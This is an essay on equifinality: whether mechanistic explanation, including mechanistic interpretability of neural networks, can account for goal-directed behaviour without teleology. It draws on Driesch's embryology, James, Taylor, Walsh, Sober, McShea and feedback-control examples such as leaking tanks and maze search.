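# Equifinality and the mechanistic explanation of goal-directed behaviour in AI systems

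## What equifinality is and why it is thought to challenge mechanism

Equifinality is the property of reaching the same end state from different starting conditions or by different routes. A simple example is a computer program that moves an agent around a small grid to a goal square. The agent reaches the goal from any starting square, and if someone puts a wall across its usual path, it goes around the wall. Two runs from different starting squares may have no square in common except the goal.

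An onlooker can explain all of this by saying that the agent moves as it does in order to reach the goal square. This is a teleological explanation, which explains behaviour by the end it serves. An engineer who examines the program can give a mechanistic explanation, which starts from the system's parts, their activities and their organisation, and traces how each input produced each move. Biologists and psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a mechanistic explanation makes a teleological one unnecessary. The question has come back with neural networks because training, rather than a programmer, produces their mechanisms, and researchers have to find out afterwards what those mechanisms are.

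The behaviour on the grid combines plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is reaching the end from many starting points. Persistence is returning to a path towards the end after a disturbance, as when the agent meets the wall. A system can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

### From regrowing polyps to systems theory

The word "equifinality" comes from experimental biology. The German biologist Hans Driesch used it in *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908) to describe what he had seen in *Tubularia*, a marine polyp that regrows its head after a cut. The new head begins as two rings inside the stem, the first traces of the tentacles. Driesch waited for both rings to appear, then cut off the outer one. Some animals kept the remaining ring, pushed out an incomplete head and added the missing part by budding. Some dissolved the ring and began the whole head again. In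 others the one ring turned into two, badly placed at first, and later growth corrected the proportions. He summed this up as "one starting-point, one end, but three different means and ways".

Driesch assumed that some difference in age or metabolism must determine which route a given polyp takes. The biologist Morgan had already found a condition of this sort in a flatworm, whose small pieces regrew their missing parts if they had food and rearranged their existing tissue if they were starving. Driesch was a vitalist, meaning he held that natural science cannot explain the phenomena of life. But he called it too easy to treat equifinality by itself as a proof of vitalism, and used the facts as part of other proofs instead.

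In *General System Theory* (1968), the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy gave equifinality the wider meaning it has now, which covers different starting points as well as different routes. He was looking for laws that would hold for systems of every kind, and he contrasted closed systems with open ones. In a closed system, the final state depends on the initial conditions. The planets' positions today fix their positions at any later date, and the final concentrations in a chemical equilibrium depend on the initial ones. An open system, which exchanges matter with its surroundings as every organism does, can reach the same final state from different starting points. Von Bertalanffy wrote that equifinality, above all in sea-urchin embryos that grew into normal animals from half an egg, led Driesch straight to vitalism, which is a blunter account than Driesch's own. Von Bertalanffy himself thought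 that open systems that settle into a steady state must show equifinality, and that they break no physical law in doing so.

According to the Principia Cybernetica Web's glossary entry *Equifinality*, he also used equifinality to distinguish organisms from physical devices, a distinction that computer models of equifinal behaviour have since blurred. The agent on the grid is a physical device in this sense, and it has this property.

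### A fixed path and a fixed end

The best-known illustration of equifinality is older than the term. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. Both move in a straight line if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the poles of the magnet, the filings press against it forever, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo soon climbs it or finds another way. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it leads to the magnet is a matter of chance, whereas with Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

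Iron filings will come to a magnet from many places on the table, so the number of starting points does little to distinguish them from Romeo. A clearer difference is that a card placed between them and the magnet stops them. James's second pair of examples works the same way. Air bubbles rising through a pail of water get trapped under an upturned jar, although a small detour would free them. A frog in the same position swims up, meets the glass, explores, goes back down and comes out under the rim. In both pairs, the main difference is persistence, in the sense of finding another route when the first is blocked.

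James took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of mind. He knew that a useful result proves little, since digestion and plant growth are useful and most people attribute them to automatic mechanism. Physiologists of his day wanted a harder test, so they altered the machinery to see whether the result stayed the same. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere machine could not do this. If the irritated skin set off the right leg as a trigger sets off its own barrel of a shotgun, they reasoned, the stump would wave in the air and the left leg would stay still. (James noted that the stump sometimes does just wave.) But if the leg moved for the purpose of removing the acid, another leg would naturally take over.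 James reported this reasoning and left open whether it did justice to the cases.

### Two neighbours of equifinality

Equifinality means that one system reaches the same end from many starting points. People confuse it with two related ideas because a single agent can be an example of all three.

Multiple realisability means that different internal mechanisms can carry out the same function or produce behaviour directed at the same goal. Suppose a researcher trains two networks on the grid from different random initial settings, and both learn to reach the goal from every square. One may compute distances over something like a map, while the other uses many local rules about corners and walls. The variety is in the mechanisms, and it would exist even if each network only ever started from one square. This makes it hard to generalise, because a correct explanation of one network may be false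 of the other.

Underdetermination means that several hypotheses fit the same observations. If the goal square is green and always sits in the top right corner, every run fits both "it goes to the green square" and "it goes to the top right corner". The agent may have a definite goal, but the observer lacks the evidence to say which one. Some of the confusion with equifinality comes from terminology, since hydrologists use "equifinality" for a version of this problem, in which many different model settings reproduce the same river records about equally well.

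### What a mechanistic explanation of a network contains

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers that represent the input, such as the layout of the grid. Each later layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer produces the output, such as a move. The numbers that the layers produce for a given input are the network's activations. Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers that govern each calculation and are the same for every input, until the outputs are good.

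An engineer can print out all of these numbers, but for most purposes the printout explains nothing. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks as the life sciences study organisms, by looking for the organised activities of the parts that matter. This involves decomposition, which breaks a behaviour down into sub-functions, and localisation, which assigns each sub-function to some part of the system. These parts are often circuits, which are groups of units and connections that took on a joint function during training, and a programmer need not have specified them.

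Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues traced it through five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Units that respond to small patches of stripes feed units for rough lines, which feed units for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. To check whether the detectors responded only to certain curved objects in the training pictures, the researchers tried artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the units responded to them all. One of the team then followed the explanation to set a curve detector's parameters by hand, and got responses very similar to those of the original. Kästner and Crook regard this rebuilding as a severe test because a wrong explanation would probably have failed it.

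Work of this kind goes by the name of mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as the search for explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the network itself and leaves aside the software around it, such as the prompts, the tools, or the rule that picks a word from the probabilities a language model puts out.
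- Ontic: it refers to things that are really there in the network. A convenient idealisation that helps people predict the output does not qualify.
- Causal-mechanistic: it names the components and their organisation, and follows the process step by step from cause to effect with no gaps. A correlation is not enough.
- Falsifiable: it makes claims that an experiment could show to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast the causal-mechanistic condition with several other types of explanation, including "telic" explanations, which refer to purpose, as when someone says that the heart is for pumping blood. The onlooker's sentence about the agent on the grid is telic, so by this definition it is not mechanistic interpretability, even if it is true. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, the highest of which asks what the goal of a computation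 is and why it is appropriate, and they want explanations at that level too. It is not obvious how this fits with excluding telic explanations, although "goal" in Marr's sense may mean little more than the task that the computation performs.

The model-level condition also matters for equifinality because the network and the grid together produce the detour round a wall. The detour takes many moves. The network computes each move, then receives a new input from the grid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that model-level explanations lose some of their power when the relation between a model and the larger system is complex.

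### The basic tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact, such as the position of the goal square, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

To find out, researchers use interventions, which are deliberate changes to a network's internals. Ablation removes or blanks out a component or a piece of information to see whether the behaviour gets worse. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see whether the behaviour changes to match the first run. Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction to make some behaviour more or less likely.

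Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine probing, ablation and patching in a test of whether a pattern of activations represents something. They adapted the test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern in the grid agent would represent the goal's position if a probe could read the position from it, if the agent navigated worse when a researcher removed that information, and if patching in the pattern from a run with the goal elsewhere made the agent behave as though the goal were there. The last condition reflects the idea that anything that can represent something must also be able to misrepresent it.

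An explanation could predict every move of the agent and still describe the wrong procedure. For example, an accurate explanation of the network with the map would also predict the moves of the network with the local rules, but it would misdescribe how that network produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well.

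Amputating the frog's foot was a kind of ablation, and Pflüger and Lewes took the survival of the frog's behaviour as a sign of purpose. Few interpretability researchers would draw that conclusion when a network's behaviour survives an ablation, since their usual first guess is that the missing part did not matter.

### The argument from equifinality

The argument from equifinality is that mechanism cannot explain, or cannot fully explain, why a goal-directed system converges on its end. In the strong version, which Von Bertalanffy attributes to Driesch, no mechanism could produce the convergence.

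1. A goal-directed system reaches the same end from many different starting conditions, and by other routes when something blocks the usual one.
2. In a mechanism, the starting conditions and the process determine the final state, so a change in either changes the final state.
3. Therefore no mechanism could reach the same end in the way that premise 1 describes.
4. Goal-directed systems do reach it. Therefore something other than mechanism, which acts with a view to the end, brings the convergence about.

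The modest version grants that a mechanism produces every move, and locates the gap in what the mechanistic explanation covers.

1. A goal-directed system reaches the same end from many different starting conditions, and by other routes when something blocks the usual one.
2. In each run a mechanism produces the behaviour, and a complete mechanistic explanation of that run gives the chain of causes from its particular start to the end.
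3. These chains differ from run to run, in the moves that the system makes and in the internal states that lead to them.
4. A list of different chains, however long, does not explain why all of them finish in the same place, or why a run from a start that nobody has tried would finish there too.
5. The goal does explain this, since the runs have in common that each move serves the same end.
6. Therefore a mechanistic explanation of goal-directed behaviour, even a complete one, leaves out something that only a teleological explanation supplies.

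## The case that goals explain what mechanisms leave out

Driesch thought he could prove the strong version's claim about mechanism, at least for embryos. His proof began with an experiment on sea-urchin eggs that did not go as he expected.

### Half an egg and a whole larva

In the 1880s the biologists August Weismann and Wilhelm Roux held that the nucleus of the egg contains a very complicated structure, that cell division splits this structure up, and that the part each cell receives determines what it becomes. If so, half an egg should grow into half an animal. In 1888 Roux reported that he had killed one of the first two cells of a frog's egg with a hot needle, and that the other had grown into half an embryo.

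Three years later Driesch tried the same thing with sea urchins, whose eggs tolerate rough treatment. He shook them at the two-cell stage until one cell died or the two separated. At first the surviving cell behaved as Roux would have predicted, dividing as if its neighbour were still there. At the stage when a normal embryo has sixteen cells, it had eight, arranged in a hemisphere. On the first evening, when the hemisphere had about two hundred cells, its rim began to bend inwards. By morning it had closed into a small, complete hollow ball. Driesch still expected it to form only half a gut, but it developed into a small, complete larva.

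He then found that one of the first four cells could form a whole larva, and so could three of them together. He also pressed eggs between glass plates, so that the first eight cells lay in one flat sheet instead of two rings of four. The nuclei then had quite different neighbours from usual, but the larvae were still normal.

These results ruled out a structure that cell division takes apart, at least in sea urchins. They did not rule out every mechanism, and Driesch did not at first think they did. According to the encyclopedia entry *Driesch, Hans Adolf Eduard (1867–1941)*, he still defended a "machine theory of life" in an 1896 essay and published his first proof of vitalism in 1899. Some other vitalists argued from the mere existence of purposeful processes. Driesch answered that this proved only teleology, and that to prove vitalism one had to exclude the possibility of a machine.

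### Why Driesch thought no machine could do it

Driesch wrote the fate of any part X of such an embryo as f(*s*, *l*, *E*), where *s* is the size of the developing piece, *l* is the position of X within it, and *E* is a constant that stands for whatever gives the species its form and proportions. He then tried to identify *E* by elimination. He ruled out outside stimuli because nothing outside the embryo marks where each organ should go. He also ruled out a chemical compound that directs growth as it breaks down, because a skeleton has many differently shaped bones made of one material. The remaining candidate was a machine, by which he meant any definite arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a definite result.

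1. Any piece of the embryo above a certain size, wherever the cut falls, can form the whole.
2. If a machine forms the whole, then every such piece must contain the complete machine.
3. The pieces overlap and vary in size, so the same bit of tissue would have to serve as one part of the machine in one piece and as a different part in the next.
4. Every bit of tissue would therefore have to be able to serve as every part of the machine. But an arrangement of distinct parts cannot stay the same when someone removes or shuffles them.
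5. Therefore no machine forms the whole, and *E* is a basic factor in nature, additional to physics and chemistry.

Driesch called this factor entelechy, Aristotle's word for something that has its end within itself. He considered it compatible with science, and the historical article *Entelechy and Energy* (2024) argues that his vitalism was closely tied to the energy physics of his time.

The argument fails because it assumes that each part of the tissue holds a different part of the machine. If each cell instead holds a full copy of the instructions and can detect roughly where it is, then every piece of tissue contains the whole machine and nothing absurd follows. Biologists later found that nearly every animal cell carries the complete genome, and that cells in an embryo detect their position by responding to chemicals whose concentration falls off across the tissue.

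Driesch had considered graded signals of this kind, spreading inwards from the two cut ends of a polyp's stem. He rejected them because he thought that differences in strength alone could not produce distinct structures, and that two independent signals would produce ends of normal size with nothing in between. But cells do switch on different genes at different concentrations, and some gradients adjust to the size of the tissue. Driesch argued by elimination, and the mechanisms he eliminated did not include gradients with these properties. He also knew that lithium salts in the water made sea-urchin embryos form their gut on the outside, with no skeleton, which suggests that chemistry helps determine the end state.

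### Taylor's laws and Noble's objection

The modest version needs nothing like entelechy. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the philosopher Charles Taylor treated teleology as a matter of the form a law takes. Under a teleological law, an event occurs because the end requires it in that situation. The grid agent, for example, steps left at a certain square because, given where the wall is, it must do so to reach the goal square. An observer can see the wall, the goal and the step, so the law can be tested. If someone moves the wall so that reaching the goal requires a step to the right, the agent should step right.

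Taylor added the stricter condition that behaviour is truly purposive only if these laws are basic, meaning that no deeper, non-teleological law accounts for them. He thought that only empirical research could show whether human and animal behaviour met this condition, and that the existing evidence did not settle the question.

The physiologist Denis Noble objected to this position in 1967 because Taylor seemed to need differences in behaviour with no corresponding difference in the nervous system, as Noble recalls in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* (2022). If there are no such gaps, every situation in which the goal requires a left step also has a physical description, and a law linking those descriptions to left steps will make the same predictions without mentioning a goal. In this sense any teleological law has a non-teleological equivalent. On the grid, the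 equivalent could be a table that lists the move for every square in every layout.

Taylor replied that there need not be any physical gap. Someone might match a series of behavioural states B1, B2, B3 with a series of neural states E1, E2, E3 and find that the neural series had no order that could explain the behaviour, while the behavioural series did. The table for the grid shows what he had in mind. It may have millions of entries with no evident pattern in them, whereas "it takes the move that shortens the remaining path" covers them all in one line. (Critics of interpretability research make a related complaint, that many different circuits can produce the same behaviour.)

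Noble found this reply very interesting, but pointed out that it conflicts with Taylor's presentation of the validity of teleological explanation as an empirical issue. If the two descriptions match at every point and differ only in how well they explain, the issue is conceptual. Noble seems right about the validity of the form of explanation, but its usefulness in a given case is still partly an empirical matter. A generalisation about goals is useful when it covers a set of events that no single mechanistic generalisation covers, and researchers might later find a mechanistic one that does. If the grid agent turned out to compute the distance from each neighbouring square to the goal and step to the square nearest the goal, the disorder in the table would disappear, and so would much of the advantage of talking about the agent's goal.

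Taylor also believed that purpose, as he analysed it, was incompatible with causal explanation, which would bring the modest version closer to the strong one. In *Charles Taylor on purpose and causation*, Sher (1975) concluded that even if Taylor's account of purpose were correct, all actions could still have causes.

The squid's giant nerve fibre, which the zoologist J. Z. Young discovered, triggers a burst of jet propulsion that carries the animal away from predators. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the mathematics of the impulse in this fibre and received a Nobel Prize in 1963. Young remarked that this was a bit like giving the prize to the typewriter rather than the author. Noble thinks the case shows that low-level explanations fail for the reason that emerged from his exchange with Taylor.

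The squid example is less clear than that. Natural selection gives a causal explanation of why squid have such a thick nerve fibre. How the escape works is a separate question, which the low-level explanation answered rather well. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations correctly predicted that thick fibres conduct faster than thin ones, which is a large part of why a thick fibre helps squid escape.

### Walsh's two complete explanations

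In *Mechanism and purpose* (2012), the philosopher Denis Walsh defends the modest version more carefully. He accepts what he calls the completeness of mechanism, so he does not look for a gap in the causes. He argues instead that teleological explanations meet the standard that a well-known account sets for good causal explanations.

1. A scientific explanation has to provide an invariance relation, which is a dependence that continues to hold across a range of changes. It also has to provide an elucidating description, which shows how one side of the relation leads to the other.
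2. In a causal-mechanistic explanation, the invariance holds between the mechanism and its effect, and the description shows how the mechanism produces the effect.
3. In a teleological explanation, the invariance holds between the goal and the means, and the description shows how the means lead to the goal.
4. Each kind of explanation therefore has everything that an explanation needs, and is complete in its own right.
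5. Neither can replace the other without some loss of explanation, so the two are autonomous.
6. Therefore events that contribute to goals have more than one complete explanation.

If an engineer changes the network's parameters, the agent's moves on the grid will change, and the engineer can trace how. This is the mechanistic relation. If the engineer leaves the parameters alone and moves the green goal square to the bottom left, the agent's moves change to ones that lead there. If a wall goes up, they change to ones that lead round it. This is the relation between goal and means, and it extends to starting squares and walls that nobody has tried, which a list of separate runs could not. Moving the square also tests the claim that the green square is the agent's goal. The claim would fail if the agent had only learned to go to the top right corner, because it would keep going there after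 the square moved.

A mechanist can answer that only ordinary causation is involved. Moving the goal square changes the network's input, the input changes the activations, and the activations change the moves. The means depend on the goal through this chain, which starts with a present signal from the goal. The later arrival at the goal causes none of it. Walsh can accept all this, since he grants that mechanism is complete. His case rests on step 5, the claim that someone who had only the chain would be missing something. That claim is plausible if "the chain" means one run after another, but much less plausible if it means a general account of how the network turns any goal position into a suitable move, because that account would also cover the untried cases.

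### Whether one event can have two complete explanations

Walsh also concludes that teleology refutes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion, which states that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. Suppose a barn burns down, and one investigator fully explains the fire by a short circuit and another by lightning. Both could be right if the two causes occurred at the same moment and each was enough by itself. But this would be a rare coincidence, and it would be very odd if every purposive movement involved one. So when two explanations of an event both seem complete, Kim asks how they are related. Perhaps each gives only part of the cause, or both describe the same cause in different words, or one depends on the other.

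Walsh calls two explanations autonomous if neither can replace the other without loss, whereas Kim calls them independent only if the facts in one do not rest on the facts in the other. On the grid, the relation between the goal and the moves comes from the network's parameters, and scrambling them would destroy it. The teleological explanation therefore depends on the mechanistic one, and Kim's principle allows an event to have both. So Walsh can be right that each explanation is worth having without contradicting Kim.

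It also matters whether the two explanations are about the same thing. Kathy Wilkes, an Oxford philosopher who debated these questions with Noble in the 1980s, wrote that she found it harder and harder to think of a real case in which an intentional and a non-intentional explanation were rivals over exactly the same fact. Activations can explain why the agent stepped left on its third move, but someone who asks why every run ends at the green square is asking about a pattern across runs. If the questions are different, Kim's principle excludes neither explanation. But then the goal does not give a second complete explanation of the third move, and the modest version is a weaker claim than Walsh's.

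### Convergence without a goal

In 1983 the philosopher Elliott Sober accepted something close to the modest version's point about separate causal chains, but his example did not involve a goal. It was the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females.

Suppose a population of 20 males and 80 females produces 160 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the males average eight offspring each and the females two. Parents with an inherited tendency to have sons will have more grandchildren than other parents, and the tendency will spread. As males become more common, their advantage shrinks, and it disappears when the numbers are equal. If the population starts with too many males, the same reasoning favours parents who tend to have daughters.

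Sober called this an equilibrium explanation. A causal explanation, in his sense, traces how the ratio actually reached its present value, generation by generation. Fisher's argument leaves out that history and shows that the ratio would have ended up the same after any of a great many histories. This convergence is equifinality, and for many purposes showing it explains the ratio better than the history does. But nobody thinks the population is trying to have equal numbers of sons and daughters.

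This is a serious problem for the modest version, which assumes that only a goal could explain the convergence. In Fisher's case, the way the process works explains it, because any departure from equal numbers corrects itself.

Whether an equilibrium explanation is causal depends on how narrowly one uses the word. Sober set it apart from causal explanation because it leaves out the particular events that led to the present sex ratio. But it does describe what the ratio depends on, and someone could in principle change those conditions and see the result. If a son took twice as much food to rear as a daughter, for example, Fisher's reasoning would predict about two daughters for each son. This looks like causal information, though more abstract than a history of particular events.

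Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit reached a similar position with what they called program explanation. In one of their examples, water boils in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass and broke a bond, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. We learn from "because the water was boiling" that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had been elsewhere. In their terms, the temperature "programs for" the crack without producing it, much as a computer program ensures a result that the electronics physically produce.

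Goals fit this pattern quite well. Saying that the agent's goal is the green square means that some chain of moves will take it there from any start, without specifying which chain. But Jackson and Pettit regarded a program explanation as information about causes, and held that only the lower-level properties produce the effect. The property that programs for the agent's arrival is also a present feature of the agent, its disposition to shorten the path from wherever it is. The goal explanation is more abstract than a trace of activations and may be the only one a person could use, but that does not make it an alternative to causal explanation.

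Fisher's population still differs from the agent and from James's Romeo. If the tendency to have sons or daughters were not heritable, the ratio would stay where it was, and the population would not switch to another way of equalising it. So a defender of teleology can say that goal-directedness is more than convergence, but must then explain what else it involves.

### Fields outside the system

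On his Duke University research site, *Teleology*, the biologist Daniel McShea proposes that all goal-directed systems have the same physical layout, in which a smaller thing moves inside a larger "field" that directs it. A homing torpedo moves within the sound spreading from the target ship, and a migrating cell in an embryo moves within a chemical gradient. The field is present almost everywhere the torpedo or cell might start, which accounts for plasticity, and almost everywhere it might stray, which accounts for persistence. In McShea's view, the influence on a goal-directed system comes from this larger field, which is already present, even though it seems to come from the future.

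The field must not control every movement. McShea describes a balance between "upper direction", which brings the thing back on course, and the freedom to wander, without which there would be no errors to recover from. He illustrates upper direction with a helium balloon. If someone moves the balloon three centimetres to the left, each atom inside it will, on average over time, shift by the same distance, although at any moment a given atom may be moving the other way. He does not regard the atoms as goal-directed, and uses the balloon only to show how a large thing can direct small things inside it without fixing each of their movements.

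Babcock and McShea (2023) use this idea in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* to argue that goals are compatible with determinism. In their view, goals require freedom only with respect to something in particular, as the atoms are free with respect to the balloon even if physical law settles every collision. This is their reply to the objection that goals require an open outcome, which can seem true since we say that a lion "tries" to catch a gazelle because it often fails. They accept materialism and assume determinism for the sake of argument, but they have doubts about mechanism, especially the view of organisms as machines built from the bottom up.

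Their quarrel with mechanism may be smaller than it sounds. The definition that Babcock and McShea quote counts as a mechanism any set of entities and activities whose organisation is responsible for a phenomenon. A torpedo together with the sound around it fits that definition. What field theory does exclude is an explanation that stops at the torpedo's casing, and this is a useful warning, since the same torpedo in silent water would home in on nothing. For artificial systems the consequence is simple. McShea uses the torpedo as a full example of goal-directedness, alongside bacteria and embryos. (It was also a favourite of those who explain goals by feedback.)

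The theory explains recovery from an error much better than it explains finding a way round an obstacle. Iron filings in a magnet's field resume their course after a nudge, but they press against James's card forever. McShea's own example of a detour is a man who drives to the post office, meets a closed road and goes another way. McShea suggests, while saying openly that he is speculating, that the field directing the man is his want, a larger-scale state of the brain that envelops his thoughts. But if states inside the system can count as fields, the theory no longer locates the source of direction outside the system, and "field" comes close to meaning whatever keeps the behaviour on course.

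### Norms that a system can fail to meet

Persistence and plasticity describe what a system does. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) think that such descriptions leave out the most important fact about goal-directed activity, that it can go wrong. They start from the philosopher Ernest Nagel's view that a part has a function only if that function contributes to a goal the system is directed at. They add that the system must act on its environment, and that the part must do its work appropriately and at the right time. They judge actions by whether they are reliable, accurate, timely and effective, none of which requires consciousness or intention. Their standard is how well or badly a living thing gets on in its environment.

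Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short, repeated sequence of three amino acids on collagen, a protein that the blood normally meets only when a vessel is damaged. Platelets cannot detect the injury itself, and Hill and colleagues call the sequence a marker for it. The response is usually right because the marker is usually reliable. But the response can also cause a clot that blocks an artery, and if a clot fails to form, a person can bleed to death.

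The example suggests a better candidate for what a mechanism leaves out, which is whether an outcome is a mistake. A platelet may use the same marker and receptor, and go through the same steps afterwards, when it helps to close a cut and when it helps to block an artery. A complete account of the platelet would not show which of the two was a mistake, because that depends on what clotting is for.

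A mechanist can reply that this again only requires knowing more causes, here those in the rest of the body. Closing a cut keeps the animal alive and blocking an artery may kill it, and both are causal facts. The disagreement is then over whether "mistake" means anything beyond "harmful to survival in this case". Hill and colleagues leave aside the old debate over whether norms are part of nature in some special sense, and ask only that biologists be able to observe mistakes and test claims about them. They also separate what goal-directedness is from what produces it. They do not want a definition to decide in advance, for example, whether birdsong counts when it is learned or when it is genetically programmed. Their account is meant to help researchers work out which mechanisms to look for, so it is hardly a rival to mechanistic explanation.

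Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, derive the standard from the fact that an organism has to keep remaking itself to exist. The heart ought to pump blood at a certain rate because the liver, the lungs and the other organs depend on it, and it depends on them. They contrast organisms with rocks, tables, cars and clouds, which do not maintain themselves this way. Habits of behaviour, they argue, support one another in a similar way and give rise to their own norms. They count a behaviour as teleological only if the system starts it in relation to a goal, adjusts it when something interferes, and ends it in a way that depends on whether the goal has been reached.

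Barandiaran and Rama conclude that teleological behaviour is "not a chain of mechanical causes". This is true if a chain means a fixed sequence in which each step triggers the next, like the trigger and barrel in Pflüger and Lewes's picture of the frog. It is less obviously true of mechanisms in general, since an engineer might be able to build a system that detects a disturbance, compensates for it and stops when it reaches its target.

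## The case that feedback and search explain goal-directed behaviour

Engineers have built systems of that kind for more than two thousand years. But a system can also reach the same end from different starts without detecting or compensating for anything, as a leaking tank can.

### A leaking tank

Suppose water runs into a tank at a constant rate *a* and leaks out at a rate proportional to *Q*, the amount inside. (Real tanks follow this rule only roughly.) If *k* is the constant of proportion, the amount changes at the rate

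dQ/dt = a − kQ

When *Q* is below a/k, more water comes in than goes out, and the amount rises. When *Q* is above a/k, the amount falls. So the tank tends towards a/k whatever it held at first. If it started with Q₀, the exact amount at time *t* is

Q(t) = a/k + (Q₀ − a/k)e^(−kt)

With an inflow of 10 litres a minute and *k* = 0.5, a/k is 20 litres. An empty tank and one that starts with 50 litres both approach it:

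| Minutes | Started empty | Started with 50 litres |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 12.64 | 31.04 |
| 4 | 17.29 | 24.06 |
| 10 | 19.87 | 20.20 |

The gap after ten minutes is about a third of a litre. If the water mixes well, this is exactly what remains of the original 50 litres. The starting state matters less over time because the water that made the difference drains away, which is why von Bertalanffy expected this behaviour from open systems.

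The tank is a counterexample to the strong version's premise that the starting conditions and the process determine the final state, so that a change in either changes it. Q₀, *a* and *k* do fix the amount of water at every moment, but it doesn't follow that a different start gives a different final state, because a rule can give the same result for many different starts. The two tanks never hold exactly the same amount of water, but no two embryos reach exactly the same normal form either.

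The tank's persistence is very limited. The level recovers if someone removes a bucketful, but if the leak widens so that *k* becomes 1, the level settles at 10 litres and stays there.

### Feedback

In the third century BC, the Greek engineer Ktesibios needed to keep the water level in his clock constant. The clock measured time by the flow of water out of a vessel and, as *The Things We Do* explains, water leaves a full vessel faster than a nearly empty one. He used a float that let water in when the level fell and shut it off when the level rose, much as in a flush toilet.

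In engineering terms this is negative feedback, in which the system's distance from its target controls a correction that reduces the distance. The simplest kind is proportional control. Suppose a pump draws *d* litres a minute from a tank with no leak, and a valve lets in *K* litres a minute for every litre the tank is short of its target. If *e* is the shortfall, then

de/dt = d − Ke

This equation has the same form as the leaking-tank equation, so the shortfall tends to *d*/*K*. If the pump draws 2 litres a minute and *K* is 2, the tank settles 1 litre below its target. Raising *K* to 8 reduces the shortfall to a quarter of a litre, but no value of *K* removes it, because the valve opens only when there is a shortfall and has to stay open to replace what the pump draws.

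Integral control removes the error by storing a running total of it. Let *z* be the total, which grows at the rate *e*, and let the valve now admit Ke + cz litres a minute, where *c* is another constant. The system can come to rest only when *z* stops changing, which means that *e* is zero. The inflow must then equal *d*, so cz = d, and the stored value exactly cancels the disturbance. With *K* = 2 and *c* = 1, the shortfall reaches about 0.74 litres a minute after the pump starts, and nine minutes later it is below a thousandth of a litre. If the pump speeds up to 3 litres a minute, *z* climbs from 2 to 3. Nobody had to tell the controller how strong the pump was. (The internal model principle, a theorem of control theory, generalises this connection between perfect correction and something inside the controller that matches the disturbance.)

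Feedback does not guarantee success. If an engineer removes the proportional part and leaves only the stored total, the same tank swings forever between 2 litres too little and 2 litres too much.

### Search over a map

Feedback on distance cannot get Romeo round a wall. In a three-by-three maze numbered row by row from 1 at the top left to 9 at the bottom right, an agent starts on square 4, at the left of the middle row, and its goal is square 6, at the right. A program that always reduces the straight-line distance to the goal moves the agent to square 5 and then to 6. But if a wall separates 5 from 6, the agent gets stuck at 5, like James's iron filings behind the card, because every square it can move to from there is further from the goal.

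A program with a map of the maze can do better by searching. It writes 0 on the goal square, 1 on every square one step away, 2 on every unmarked square one step from those, and so on until it has numbered every square it can. With the wall in place, the numbers are:

```
3   2   1
4   3 | 0
3   2   1
```

The agent then always moves to a neighbouring square with a lower number. From square 5 it goes up or down, which increases its straight-line distance from the goal but reduces the steps left from 3 to 2. If it goes up to square 2 and finds a new wall between 2 and 3, the program adds the wall to the map and numbers the squares again. The agent then goes back through 5 and takes the lower route. If walls surround the goal, the numbering never reaches the agent and the program can report that there is no route.

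William James used this kind of persistence to distinguish Romeo from iron filings, but here every step of it is mechanical. The goal affects the agent's moves through the zero that marks it on the map, which is there before the first move. The map also has to stay accurate. If nothing updates it when a wall goes up, the agent will keep trying to walk through the wall.

### Control by error as a definition of purpose

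In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used feedback to give a general account of goals. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces their essay to the war work of the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor. The device was meant to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

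"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour teleological when it is controlled by the difference between the system's present state and the final state. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition. A clock does not, although someone made it for a purpose, because it does not move towards a final state. A snake's strike has a goal but no feedback, since it is over too quickly for signals from the prey to correct it.

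Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished feedback with prediction from feedback without it. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. They thought teleology had fallen into disrepute because people took it to require a cause that comes after its effect. Control by error requires no such cause and is compatible with determinism.

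Rosenblueth and colleagues drew their most striking evidence from failures of feedback. A machine steering towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, overshoot further the other way and finally miss. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordination, do something similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls the feedback in purposeful movement. Their proposal shows how explaining goals in terms of feedback can lead to a hypothesis about a mechanism, although the similarity between the machine's movements and the patients' is only weak evidence for it.

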